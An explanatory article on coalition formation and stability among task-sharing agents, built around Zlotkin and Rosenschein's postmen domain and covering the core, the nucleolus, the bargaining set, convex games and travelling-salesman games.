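# Coalition formation and stability among agents that share tasks, and the cryptographic protocols proposed for it

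## What is a task-sharing coalition?

A task-sharing coalition is a group of agents that pool their jobs and redistribute them among themselves, because doing the jobs together takes less effort than doing them separately. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. In the standard example, several postmen start from the same post office, each with letters to deliver around town, and must return there afterwards. Only walking counts as effort. If two of them have letters for the same street, one can deliver both sets and save the other the trip.

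With three or more postmen, sharing gets harder, because two of them may do better by sharing only with each other and leaving the third out. Cooperative game theory, the part of game theory about players who can make binding agreements in groups, covers which groups will form, how the members should split what they save, and whether the split will hold. Cryptography is useful when the agents need a random draw that none of them can rig. A separate use is to let agents divide the savings without showing one another their private figures.

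The postmen example comes from Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how separate automated systems can work together. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, set the problem for exactly two agents. They had in mind machines with different owners. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, give the example of AT&T and MCI computers that balance message traffic between two telephone networks, each acting in its own company's interest.

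Two agents either make a deal or don't, but in a larger group, some agents can also make a deal without the rest. *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) extends the analysis of deals from two agents to any number. Most earlier work on larger groups relied on voting and similar procedures, which bind every agent to the group's decision and don't allow a subgroup to make its own agreement.

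### Tasks, costs and encounters

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the general setting a task oriented domain. It consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function c. For any finite set of tasks X, c(X) is the cost to one agent of doing everything in X by itself. The empty set has a cost of zero, and c is monotonic, meaning that adding tasks to a set never lowers its cost. For the postmen, a task is an address to visit, and c(X) is the length of the shortest round trip from the post office through every address in X.

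The cost function depends only on the set of tasks. All agents therefore have the same cost for the same tasks, and what other agents are doing doesn't affect that cost. This second condition excludes settings where actions have side effects. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the example of a husband who drives the only car to work and so makes his wife's plan to drive impossible, even if he didn't intend to. Postmen can't interfere with each other in this way, and one can't deliver another's letter by accident, because someone has to hand it over first.

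An encounter is one concrete case, such as one morning's sacks. Formally, it is a list (T₁, …, Tₙ), where Tᵢ is the set of tasks agent i must do.

Many situations fit the definition. Two programs that query the same database may both need the records of all female employees, one to find the high earners and the other to find the long-serving employees. One program can fetch the records for both. Two offices may both have faxes to send to London and Paris. If the only charge is for opening a connection, one office can send all the London faxes and the other all the Paris faxes.

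What these examples have in common is that pooling never hurts. A domain is subadditive if, for all finite sets of tasks X and Y,

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).

A postman with two sets of addresses, X and Y, can walk the best round for X, return to the post office, and then walk the best round for Y. The best combined round can't be longer than these two rounds together, and it is often shorter because some addresses lie on the way to others.

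The results below can fail if agents need not return to the post office. Suppose the agents are delivery drivers who may stop wherever they finish, and two warehouses lie one unit from the depot in opposite directions. Either delivery alone takes 1 unit of travel. One driver doing both must go out, come back and go out again, travelling 3 units, which is more than 1 + 1. This delivery domain is therefore not subadditive, so the results do not hold for it.

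### What a coalition is worth

An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of doing its own tasks alone minus the cost of the tasks it takes on under the deal. A postman who would have walked five miles and now walks three has a utility of two.

The 1989 paper gives an example in which eight places, a to h, lie in order on a ring road, each one unit from the next, with the post office at a. Postman A has letters for b and f, and Postman B has one letter, for e. Alone, each has to walk 8 units, because B goes four out and four back, and A can do no better than a full circle. A full circle passes every address, so one postman can deliver all three letters in 8 units. This cuts their combined walking from 16 units to 8, and if they toss a fair coin to decide who walks, each has an expected gain of 4.

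One postman should do everything because sharing the work out costs more. If A took only b (cost 2) and B took e and f (cost 8), the total would be 10, and every other split on this ring that gives both of them work costs even more. In general, subadditivity means that dividing the pooled tasks into separate batches never costs less than doing them all in one batch, and it usually costs more.

This holds for distance but not for time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that two postmen working at once may finish sooner than one, and that different deals would become attractive if everyone had to wait at the post office until the last letter was delivered.

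A coalition, then, is a group of agents that redistributes its tasks among its own members, and its value is the most its members can save by doing so. Write S for the group. In a subadditive domain,

v(S) = (the sum of c(Tᵢ) over all members i of S) − c(the union of all their task sets).

For the two postmen this gives 8 + 8 − 8 = 8. An agent on its own has a value of zero because it saves nothing. If two members have the same task, the union contains it only once, which produces the saving in the fax example.

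The formula fails in the delivery domain. For the two drivers it gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, although they could make their own trips and lose nothing.

### Why the whole group saves the most

An encounter in which every possible group has a value is what game theorists call a coalition game with transferable utility. The game consists of a set N of agents and a function v that assigns a number to each subset of N. Peters (2015), in *Cooperative Games with Transferable Utility*, suggests thinking of this number as an amount of money that the subset's members can split in any way. The game does not specify how the agents bargain or in what order they speak.

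The value of a coalition must also not depend on what outsiders do. This is often a strong assumption, but for postmen it follows from the cost function, because the length of a road doesn't depend on who else walks it.

A coalition structure is a division of the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) count seven possible coalitions and five coalition structures for three agents. We can show all five by adding a postman C to the ring road, with one letter to deliver to c, two units from the post office. Alone, C walks 4 units.

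| Coalition structure | Total distance walked | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 20 | 0 |
| A with B; C alone | 12 | 8 |
| A with C; B alone | 16 | 4 |
| B with C; A alone | 16 | 4 |
| A, B and C together | 8 | 12 |

The full coalition, the one that contains all the agents, saves the most. This is no accident of the numbers. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions can always do at least as well merged as apart, that is, if v(S) + v(V) ≤ v(S ∪ V) whenever S and V have no member in common. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state as a theorem that every encounter in a subadditive domain gives a superadditive game, and the reason is short. Take the value of the merged group and subtract the values of the two parts. The stand-alone costs cancel, since each agent appears once on either side, and what remains is

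c(tasks of S) + c(tasks of V) − c(tasks of S and V together).

Subadditivity is the condition that this is never negative, so merging groups never reduces the total saving. Any coalition structure can therefore be merged, one group at a time, into the full coalition without the total ever falling.

The theorem is about the total, but agents care about their own shares. Two postmen may still prefer to leave together if the third takes too large a share. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. Some encounters have no such division, even though the full coalition saves the most.

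### Dividing the savings without money

In the usual theory, the members of a coalition can settle their shares with side payments, which transfer utility from one agent to another as part of the agreement. Airiau (2013) states explicitly in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* that, under this convention, everything has a price and agents use one currency both to compare outcomes and to pay each other.

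Without such payments, agents can fail to agree on a beneficial deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this with the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which agents push tiles into holes. Three agents each want a different hole filled, and each would need 7 steps to do it alone. In the best joint plan, agent 1 fills the holes of both others in 3 steps, and either agent 2 or agent 3 fills agent 1's hole in one step. This saves 17 of the 21 steps. Yet agent 1 saves only 4 steps and would save 6 in a deal with just one of the others, so it prefers the smaller group. Agents 2 and 3 save 6½ steps each on average. If each could transfer 1½ of those to agent 1, it would save 7 and have no reason to prefer the pair. But they can't transfer part of their savings, because an agent can only fill another's hole or leave it unfilled.

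Postmen have the same problem, because a letter can't be usefully divided. Agents can get around it with a lottery called an all-or-nothing deal. They agree on a probability for each agent and draw once, and the chosen agent carries out everyone's tasks while the rest do nothing. This keeps the work in one efficient batch, and the agents bargain over the probabilities, which they can adjust as finely as they like.

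Suppose agent i does all the work with probability pᵢ. Its expected utility uᵢ is then its stand-alone cost minus its expected share of the pooled cost:

uᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − pᵢ × c(all tasks).

Turned round, the same equation gives the odds that produce any division the agents want:

pᵢ = (c(Tᵢ) − uᵢ) ÷ c(all tasks).

If the utilities add up to v(N), the probabilities add up to 1, because the stand-alone costs minus the total saving equal the cost of the pooled work. For postmen A and B to gain 5 each and postman C to gain 2, A and B must each walk with probability 3/8 and C with probability 1/4.

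The lottery falls short of money only in that it limits how much an agent can gain. A probability cannot go below zero, so an agent can gain at most its whole stand-alone cost, which it saves by never walking. An equal division of the 12 units among the three postmen reaches this limit for C. Each postman gains 4, so A and B toss a coin and C always stays at the post office. C could gain 5 only if paid in some other currency. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept the limit because they go on to divide gains by the Shapley value, which is based on each agent's average contribution and never gives an agent more than its stand-alone cost.

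The lottery can substitute for payment only if the agents judge a gamble by its average payoff. The paper on state oriented domains assumes that designers build their agents this way, which is easier to accept for programs than for people. For example, such an agent would choose a 51% chance of $100 over a sure $50.

### What the theory takes for granted

All the calculations so far need every agent's task set as an input, and the basic theory assumes that everyone knows these sets. Zlotkin and Rosenschein introduce this assumption and then drop it in the second half of the same paper, where a postman may hide a letter or invent one if the resulting deal leaves him better off.

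Agreements must also be binding. In the 1989 paper, each agent can check whether the other has delivered the letters it promised, and in the 1996 paper on mechanism design, an outside authority can enforce a deal once it is public. An all-or-nothing deal depends on enforcement more than most agreements do. Postman C, for example, agreed to a one-in-four chance of walking. If C is chosen, C must walk a round of 8 units, when delivering the one letter for c would take 4, so C now gains by breaking a deal that was worth making beforehand. Reputation can't hold C to the deal either, since Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that each negotiation is isolated from past and future ones.

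Finally, the formula for v(S) includes the cost of doing tasks but not the cost of finding partners, exchanging messages or planning the joint round. Sandholm and colleagues argue that many real games are not superadditive for this reason. They cite communication costs and possible antitrust penalties, and add that a merged group's planning problem may be harder to solve than those of its parts. Postmen would run into this difficulty fairly soon, because the shortest round through a long list of addresses is very hard to find. If the extra cost of organising a larger group exceeds what the group saves on its tasks, the merger loses money, and the full coalition may no longer be the best one to form.

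## When is a coalition stable?

If organising a larger group costs nothing, the full coalition saves the most, but it will form only if its members accept how it divides the saving. A division is stable when no agent or group of agents could do better by rejecting it and making a separate deal. They can reject it only before it binds them. Once the postmen have signed and drawn lots, an outside authority enforces the result, so stability depends on which proposals they would sign.

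### Individual, group and coalition rationality

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for what the agents gain under a proposed division. Zlotkin and Rosenschein test the division against three conditions. Individual rationality requires that no agent end up worse off than it would be on its own. An agent on its own saves nothing, so this means uᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i. Group rationality requires the gains to add up to everything the full coalition saves:

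u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = v(N).

If they added up to less, the agents could share out the remainder and all be better off. Coalition rationality is a condition on every group, large or small. For each group S,

(the sum of uᵢ over all members i of S) ≥ v(S).

If the members of S together received less than v(S), they could leave, save v(S) on their own, and each get more than before.

Coalition rationality implies the other two conditions. For a single agent, it is individual rationality. For the group of all agents, it requires the gains to total at least v(N), and the agents can't share out more than they save, so the total must equal v(N). Names for the conditions vary between authors. Airiau calls the condition on every group "group rationality" and the condition on the total "efficiency".

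The core is the set of divisions that satisfy coalition rationality. On the ring road, A and B save 8 as a pair, either of them saves 4 with C, and all three together save 12. The core here is large and includes the equal division of 4 each. Under that division, A and B together get 8, exactly what they could save without C, and each of the other pairs also gets 8, though it could save only 4 on its own. If C demanded 5, A and B would be left with 7 and would do better on their own.

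A division can be in the core and still look unfair. On the ring road, the core also contains the division that gives A 8, B nothing and C 4. Under it, B delivers everybody's letters every time, while A and C stay at the post office. B loses nothing, because B has to walk 8 units anyway. B and C would save 4 as a pair, which C already gets, and A and B would save 8, which A already gets. Neither A nor C would therefore gain by leaving with B, so B cannot use the threat of leaving to get a share of the savings.

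### Three postmen with two letters each

Some encounters have an empty core. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example with three postmen and six addresses, a to f, on a map where every stretch of road is one unit long. Postman 1 has letters for a and d, postman 2 for b and e, and postman 3 for c and f. Each can deliver his own letters by walking 4 units. One postman can deliver any two postmen's letters by walking 5 units, but delivering all three postmen's letters takes 8. Each pair saves 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 units, and the full coalition saves 12 − 8 = 4.

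For no pair to want to leave, the gains must satisfy

u₁ + u₂ ≥ 3, u₁ + u₃ ≥ 3 and u₂ + u₃ ≥ 3.

Adding the three lines counts each postman's gain twice, so the total must be at least 9/2 = 4.5. The postmen have only 4 to share, so however they divide it, some pair receives less than 3.

The difficulty comes from how the cost grows. Adding a second sack to a 4-unit round lengthens it by 1 unit, but adding a third lengthens it by 3. Any two postmen can therefore save 3 of the 4 units that all three would save together, and whoever joins last adds only 1 more.

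Zlotkin and Rosenschein trace what happens if the postmen keep leaving for better offers:

| Who has agreed to work together | Gains of postmen 1, 2 and 3 | The better offer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 1, 2 | 1 and 2 have 2 between them and would save 3 as a pair |
| 1 and 2 | 1½, 1½, 0 | 3 offers 2 a gain of 2 and keeps 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 proposes that all three rejoin, with ⅓ more for each |
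| All three | ⅓, 2⅓, 1⅓ | 1 and 3 have 1⅔ between them and would save 3 as a pair |

Each move benefits every postman who makes it, and after the last row the process can start again. The postmen can produce each of these divisions by lottery, without using money. In the second row, postmen 1 and 2 toss a fair coin to decide who walks the 5-unit round. In the third, postman 2 walks it with probability 2/5 and postman 3 with probability 3/5.

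A coalition of two isn't stable either. When two postmen share 3 units, one of them gets 1½ or less. The postman left out has nothing, so he can offer that member a little more and still gain from the new partnership. No coalition structure in this encounter is stable, however its coalitions share their savings.

### When does a stable division exist?

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives an exact test for whether the core is empty. Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) found it independently.

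Imagine that agents can split their time among several coalitions. Give every group S a weight λ(S), zero or more, which stands for the fraction of their time that its members spend in it. Each agent must account for all of its time, so for every agent i,

(the sum of λ(S) over all groups S that contain i) = 1.

The core contains at least one division if and only if, for every set of weights that meets this requirement,

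(the sum of λ(S) × v(S) over all groups S) ≤ v(N).

A stable division of the savings exists exactly when no arrangement in which agents split their time among groups would save more than all of them working together full time.

One direction is easy to prove. If a division is in the core, multiplying the core condition for each group S by λ(S) and adding up the results gives each agent's gain a total weight of 1. The left-hand sides therefore add up to v(N), so the weighted sum of values on the right is at most v(N). The other direction relies on the duality theorem of linear programming, which is optimization under linear constraints. The theorem implies that the smallest total that would satisfy every group equals the largest weighted sum any part-time arrangement can reach.

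For the three postmen, each pair gets a weight of ½ and every other group a weight of zero. Each postman belongs to two pairs, so his weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, which is more than 4, so the core is empty. The pairs' own conditions required the same total of 4.5.

With three agents in a superadditive game, only this half-time arrangement of pairs needs checking, because superadditivity guarantees the other conditions. A stable division exists if v(N) is at least half the sum of the three pairs' values. On the ring road, half that sum is 8 and the full coalition saves 12. In the encounter with the empty core, a stable division would require the postmen's full round to be 7.5 units or less. Airiau repeats a boundary example from Kahan and Rapoport in which the pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70, half their sum is 120, and all three agents together are also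 worth 120. The core contains only the division 50, 40 and 30, and it would be empty if the full coalition were worth any less.

The test takes more computation as the number of agents grows, because each possible group adds a condition and twenty agents can form more than a million groups. Airiau cites a result by Conitzer and Sandholm that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard even for superadditive games, so no known method is fast in every large case.

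### What to ask for when the core is empty

The postmen still have 4 units to share, more than any pair can save, so it is worth looking for a way to divide them. Game theorists have proposed several weaker standards, most of which use the excess of a coalition, which is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive under a given division. A positive excess is the amount the coalition would gain by leaving, and a division is in the core when no coalition has a positive excess. If the postmen gain 1, 1 and 2, the pair made up of postmen 1 and 2 has an excess of 3 − 2 = 1. If each gains 1⅓, every pair receives 2⅔ and has an excess of ⅓.

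Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings argue in *Computational Coalition Formation* that a group would often not bother to leave for a tiny gain. They allow every group an excess of up to ε, meaning that it may receive up to ε less than it could gain on its own. The least core is the set of divisions that remain when ε is as small as it can be. For the three postmen, the smallest possible ε is ⅓. The three pairs' receipts always add up to 8, twice the total gain, so the average pair receives 2⅔ and some pair must fall at least ⅓ short of 3. Only the equal division leaves no pair more than ⅓ short.

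The equal division is stable if finding a partner and drawing up a separate deal costs a pair more than ⅓ of a unit, or if any group that leaves is fined that much. Airiau also describes a version that counts the cost of leaving per member, where ⅙ each is enough. If leaving is free, the least core doesn't keep the group together, since two postmen could still leave and get 1½ each.

An outside party could also stabilise the full coalition by adding money to its savings on condition that nobody leaves (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009, *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*). The cost of stability is the smallest payment that makes the core non-empty. The three postmen need at least 4.5 in total for no pair to gain by leaving, but they save only 4, so the cost is 0.5. Each postman then gains 1.5.

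The postmen's lottery could provide this subsidy without money. Suppose the postmaster agrees to walk the 8-unit round with probability 1/16, and each postman with probability 5/16. The postmaster then expects to walk 0.5 units. Each postman expects to walk 2.5 units instead of the 4 he would have walked alone, a gain of 1.5. A postmaster who cared about total walking would find this worthwhile, because his half unit preserves a joint saving of 4, whereas a pair would save only 3.

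Unlike the least core, the subsidy completely removes the agents' incentive to leave, but it needs a sponsor and can be expensive. Bachrach, Rosenschein and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n agents the subsidy needed is at most (√n − 1) × v(N), and that it comes close to this limit in some large games. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times the total they save by cooperating.

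The kernel is a standard for sharing within a coalition that has already formed. For two members i and j, the strength of i's threat to leave j behind is the largest excess among all groups that contain i but not j. A division is in the kernel if every two members of the same coalition have equally strong threats against each other, except that a member already receiving only its stand-alone value need not give up more, however strong the other's threat.

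When the gains are 1, 1 and 2, postman 1 can threaten postman 3 by proposing to leave with postman 2. Those two could gain 3 together and now have 2, so the excess is 1. Postman 3's best threat against 1 is also to leave with 2, but they already have 3 between them, so the excess is zero. Postman 1 therefore has a claim on part of 3's gain. Airiau describes a method due to Stearns in which the weaker member pays the stronger half the difference between their excesses. Here 3 pays 1 half a unit, and the gains become 1½, 1 and 1½. Postman 2 now has a stronger threat against each of the others than they have against him. If 1 pays him ¼, the gains are 1¼, 1¼ and 1½, and further payments bring all three ever closer to 1⅓.

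Stearns's method always approaches a division in the kernel, and such a division always exists if the agents can divide their savings without leaving anyone worse off than they would be alone. The method may need infinitely many steps, so in practice a program stops once the threats are nearly equal. The program must also recalculate the threats after every payment by going through all the groups. Shehory and Kraus made the calculation manageable by considering only groups within a fixed range of sizes.

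The kernel doesn't help agents choose which coalition to form. If postmen 1 and 2 pair up and save 1½ units each, their threats are equal, because either could leave and pair with postman 3 instead. This division is in the kernel for that coalition structure, even though the three postmen together save only 3 units of a possible 4.

The nucleolus is a single division, which can be found by narrowing down the least core. The least core contains the divisions that make the largest excess of any group as small as possible. Of these, the procedure keeps the ones that make the second-largest excess as small as possible, then the third-largest, and so on until only one division is left. For the three postmen, this is again 1⅓ each, because the equal division is the only one in the least core.

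The core of the ring road example contains many divisions. Under the equal division of 4 each, A and B together have an excess of zero, so they could leave without losing anything. The nucleolus gives 5 to A, 5 to B and 2 to C, and every smaller group, including each postman alone, would lose at least 2 by leaving. The least core also gives C 2, but it allows any split of the other 10 that gives A and B at least 4 each. Comparing the next-largest excesses leaves only the split of 5 each.

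The nucleolus always gives exactly one answer. It belongs to the kernel, and also to the core whenever the core isn't empty, so agents who adopt it get a stable answer if one exists. Finding it generally means solving a series of optimisation problems, each with a condition for every group. The nucleolus also counts a shortfall of one unit equally whether it falls on a pair or on a group of fifty, and agents may not agree to that. In the three-postmen encounter, a pair can still gain ⅓ by leaving under the nucleolus, as under the least core.

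### One agent leaving, or several together

Core stability assumes that any set of agents can plan a departure together. A weaker assumption is that agents move one at a time. A coalition structure is Nash stable if no agent would prefer to move to another existing coalition, or to work alone, while everyone else stays put. It is individually stable if no agent could gain from such a move without making an existing member of the coalition it joins worse off, in which case that coalition would refuse it.

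Theorists use these two definitions mainly for hedonic games, in which agents care about which coalition they are in and can't compensate one another with side payments. To apply them to the postmen, suppose every coalition must divide its saving equally. Each member then gets 1½ in a pair and 1⅓ in the full coalition.

| Coalition structure | Gains | Nash stable? | Individually stable? | Can a group leave so that all its members gain? |
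|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0, 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 with 2; 3 alone | 1½, 1½, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| All three | 1⅓, 1⅓, 1⅓ | Yes | Yes | Yes, any pair |

When all three postmen are together, none would gain by leaving alone, so the full coalition is Nash stable, even though any two would like to leave as a pair. When postmen 1 and 2 are a pair, postman 3 would like to join them, so this structure is not Nash stable. It is individually stable, because 1 and 2 would each drop from 1½ to 1⅓ by admitting him and would therefore refuse.

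The equal-shares rule also stops the cycle of defections. Postman 3 can't tempt postman 2 away from postman 1, because he can offer only the 1½ that postman 2 already has. The cycle can occur only if the postmen can bargain over shares, which side payments or the lottery allow.

Nash stability is enough when agents cannot arrange to leave together, for example because they deal only with a central organiser. Postmen who sort their letters in the same room can easily arrange this, so they need an outcome in the core, where no group can gain by leaving.

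### Would the leavers hold together?

A division is outside the core if any group could do better by leaving, even if the group's gains would not last. In the table of defections, postmen 1 and 2 left for 1½ each, but postman 3 then tempted postman 2 away, leaving postman 1 with nothing when his original share was 1. If postman 1 had foreseen this, he might have stayed, and the original division would have been more stable than the core conditions suggest.

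Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, raises and answers a version of this objection, that the leaving group may be unable to reach an agreement that no smaller group inside it would break. He calls a single agent credible, and calls a larger group credible if it has some division that no credible smaller group within it would reject. He allows only credible groups to object to a division.

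Ignoring objections from groups that aren't credible leaves the core unchanged. Suppose such a group could improve on some division. Whatever plan it makes, some credible smaller group inside it can do better still. That smaller group would also do better than under the original division, so it has a credible objection to that division.

This argument covers only splits within the leaving group. Postmen 1 and 2 pass Ray's test, since neither would gain by leaving the pair to work alone. But their pair breaks up because of an offer from postman 3, who was never a member.

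The bargaining set, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced, contains every proposed division for which the targeted agent can counter each objection. Agent i objects to agent j's share by naming a group that includes i but not j, and a split of that group's value that gives i more than the proposal does and the other members no less. Agent j counters by naming a group that includes j but not i, and a split of its value that gives every member at least what the proposal did. Anyone whom i had also invited must receive at least what i offered.

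With the equal division of 1⅓ each, suppose postman 1 objects to postman 3's share and proposes to leave with postman 2. Postman 1 wants more than 1⅓ for himself, so he can offer postman 2 less than 1⅔. The objection fails because postman 3 can match any such offer out of the 3 units that he and postman 2 would save together, and still keep his own 1⅓. When the gains are 1, 1 and 2, postman 1 can offer postman 2 a gain of 1½, and postman 3 can't match it. He would need 3½ units to give postman 2 the same 1½ and keep his own 2, but the pair saves only 3. Checking the other possibilities shows that the equal division is the only way of sharing the 4 units that belongs to the bargaining set.

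In *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*, Davis and Maschler proved that an agreement of this kind always exists for the full coalition. A key step in their proof is showing that unanswerable objections can't form a cycle, although defections can. They first show that if i has an unanswerable objection against j, then any group that contains j and has at least as large an excess as i's group must also contain i.

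Suppose postman 1 had an unanswerable objection against 2, 2 had one against 3, and 3 had one against 1. Suppose also that, of the three objecting groups, the one 1 would use against 2 has the largest excess. This group contains 1, so it must also contain 3, because 3 has an unanswerable objection against 1. For the same reason, since it contains 3, it must contain 2. But the group 1 uses against 2 excludes 2 by definition, so such a cycle is impossible.

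This only partly answers the objection to the core. A postman who looks one move ahead would accept the equal division, because he can't be sure of keeping what he gains by leaving. But two postmen who don't think about 3's reply will still leave. The test also stops after one reply, so it doesn't check whether the group in 3's counter-offer would survive a new offer from 1, and in this encounter it might not.

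The bargaining set can also contain divisions that reward an agent who contributes nothing. *The bargaining set*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which six voters share a prize of 1 if at least three votes are in favour. Five of them have one vote each, and the sixth has none. Yet the bargaining set contains the division that gives 1/7 to each of the five and 2/7 to the sixth. The others can object, but the sixth can counter every objection by forming a group with voters who would be no worse off in it.

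In convex games, which include every encounter in a concave domain, taking counter-offers into account does not change which divisions of the payoff are stable. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013) state in the textbook chapter *The bargaining set* that the bargaining set of a convex game is the same as its core, which is never empty.

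## Which task domains always allow a stable division?

Agents in a concave domain can always find a stable division, so whoever designs them need not test each morning's encounter separately.

### From concave costs to convex games

A task oriented domain is concave if adding tasks to a larger set never costs more than adding them to a smaller set inside it. For finite sets of tasks X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y,

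c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).

The fax domain is concave because adding the faxes in Z costs one connection for each city that isn't already on the list, and a longer list leaves fewer new cities. Every concave domain is also subadditive, because when X is empty the concavity condition becomes c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(Z).

Agent i's contribution to a group S is the amount by which the group's saving grows when i joins. Write T(S) for the pooled tasks of the group. When i joins, the stand-alone costs grow by c(Tᵢ) and the cost of the pooled tasks rises as well, so

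v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = c(Tᵢ) − [c(T(S) ∪ Tᵢ) − c(T(S))].

Agent i's stand-alone cost is the same whichever group i joins. The bracketed term is the extra cost that i's tasks add to the pool. In a concave domain, this extra cost never rises as the group and its pool grow, so i's contribution never falls. A game with this property is convex. Zlotkin and Rosenschein write this condition as v(S) + v(V) ≤ v(S ∪ V) + v(S ∩ V) for all groups S and V.

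Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a non-empty core. In such a game, a division is stable if the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the value it adds to the group it joins. The shares therefore add up to v(N).

Suppose everyone has joined in numerical order, and agents 2, 5 and 7 then consider leaving. Agent 5 received its contribution to the group 1, 2, 3, 4. If the three had formed their own group in the same order, agent 5 would have joined only agent 2 and contributed no more than it did to the larger group. The same is true of agents 2 and 7. The three agents' contributions to the smaller group add up to exactly what that group can save, so together they already have at least that much. The argument works for any group and any order.

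Ichiishi showed in 1981 that, conversely, a game is convex if every joining order gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of the divisions from all the joining orders, and any average of core divisions is also in the core, so the Shapley value is stable in a convex game.

*On the Submodularity of Multi-depot Traveling Salesman Games* (Platz, 2019) lists further advantages of convex games. Every smaller group in a convex game also has a non-empty core, so if one agent drops out, the others can still find a stable division. The kernel also contains only one division, the nucleolus, so agents who prefer the kernel no longer have to argue with those who prefer the nucleolus.

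### Three postmen on a tree

Suppose a trunk road of length 3 leads from the post office to a junction, and three branches of length 1 lead from there to three houses. Three postmen each have one letter for a different house. Alone, a postman walks 8 units, going out and back along the trunk and one branch. One postman can deliver two letters in 10 units, or all three in 12. Each pair therefore saves 16 − 10 = 6, and the full coalition saves 24 − 12 = 12.

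If the postmen join in the order 1, 2, 3, postman 1 saves nothing. Each of the others adds 2 units to the round instead of walking 8 alone, which contributes a saving of 6. The division (0, 6, 6) gives 6 to postmen 1 and 2 together, 6 to 1 and 3, and 12 to 2 and 3, so no pair could do better by leaving. A lottery produces this division if postman 1 walks the round with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Postman 1 then expects to walk 8 units, the same as if he worked alone, so his expected share includes the whole trunk road.

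The agent who gets nothing under (0, 6, 6) might reasonably object, and he doesn't have to accept that division. The other orders give (6, 0, 6) and (6, 6, 0), and the core consists of these three divisions and all their weighted averages, with the equal division of 4 each in the middle.

On this tree the extra cost of a sack doesn't rise after the first. It does rise in the three-postmen encounter that has no stable division:

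| | Cost of one, two and three sacks | Extra cost of each sack | Contribution on joining first, second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk road with three branches | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 2, 2 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Encounter with an empty core | 4, 5, 8 | 4, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 1 |

The proof of Shapley's theorem fails in the second row, where it compares a larger group with a smaller one. Postman 3 joins last and contributes 1, but he would contribute 3 if he joined postman 1 alone. If each postman takes his contribution, postmen 1 and 3 get 0 + 1 = 1 in total, but they could save 3 by leaving together.

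### Which maps are safe for postmen?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that the postmen domain is concave when the roads form a tree and only subadditive when the map can have any shape. A tree has one route to each address, so the shortest round uses each road it needs twice, once going out and once coming back. New letters lengthen the round by twice the length of the roads they add, and adding other addresses to the round first can only reduce that extra length.

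Other maps offer a choice of routes, and choosing a route to deliver one letter can rule out the route that would suit another. Suppose three separate lanes lead from the post office to a farm, each 2 units long with a house halfway. A postman with a letter for the farm walks 4 units, and he can pass two of the houses on the way by going out along one lane and back along another. If he has letters for the farm and one house, a letter for a second house therefore adds no distance. A letter for the third house then adds 2 units, because he already needs both legs of the trip to pass the first two.

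Concavity is enough for stability but isn't necessary, so encounters on this map, which isn't concave, may still have stable divisions. For example, four postmen might have one letter each, one for the farm and one for each of the three houses. They would walk 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 units alone and 6 together, a saving of 4. The farm's postman and any two others can save all 4 without the last one, so the last one can't demand any of it. This applies to each of the three house postmen, so the only stable division gives the whole 4 to the farm's postman, who never has to walk.

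Herer and Penn (1995), in *Characterizations of naturally submodular graphs*, identified exactly which maps make the costs concave however long the roads are. They also showed how to recognise such a map in time proportional to the number of places on it. Platz restates their result as a cut condition. A map fails if it has two places that, once any road directly joining them is removed, can be cut off from each other by closing three or more other places, with every closure necessary.

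Trees pass because one closure is always enough, and the ring road passes because it never needs more than two. The map with three lanes fails because cutting the farm off from the post office requires closing all three houses. A street grid two blocks by two also fails, so most town centres probably do too. A map fails if some choice of road lengths breaks concavity, so its costs may still be concave on the actual lengths.

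The guarantee for trees holds only with a single post office. Platz finds that with several depots, each with its own vehicle, it can fail even on a straight road. For example, a road 4 units long has a depot at each end and houses at 1, 2 and 3 units. Serving the middle house takes 4 units of travel, and the vehicle can serve one of the neighbouring houses on the way. Serving the other neighbour as well adds 2 units.

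### Travelling-salesman games

Operations researchers have studied the same question in travelling-salesman games, where each player is a place that a vehicle must visit and the players share the cost of the shortest round trip. Dividing the cost is equivalent to dividing the saving, because each player's share of the cost is its stand-alone cost minus its share of the saving.

Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, collect the known limits on how many players a traveling salesman game can have before its core may be empty. If every distance is the same in both directions, the core is never empty with five players or fewer and can be empty with six. If distances may depend on direction, as with one-way streets, the core can be empty with four players but not with three. The core can be empty even when distances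 are straight lines on a flat map, as Faigle, Fekete and colleagues (1998) show by example in *On approximately fair cost allocation in Euclidean TSP games*.

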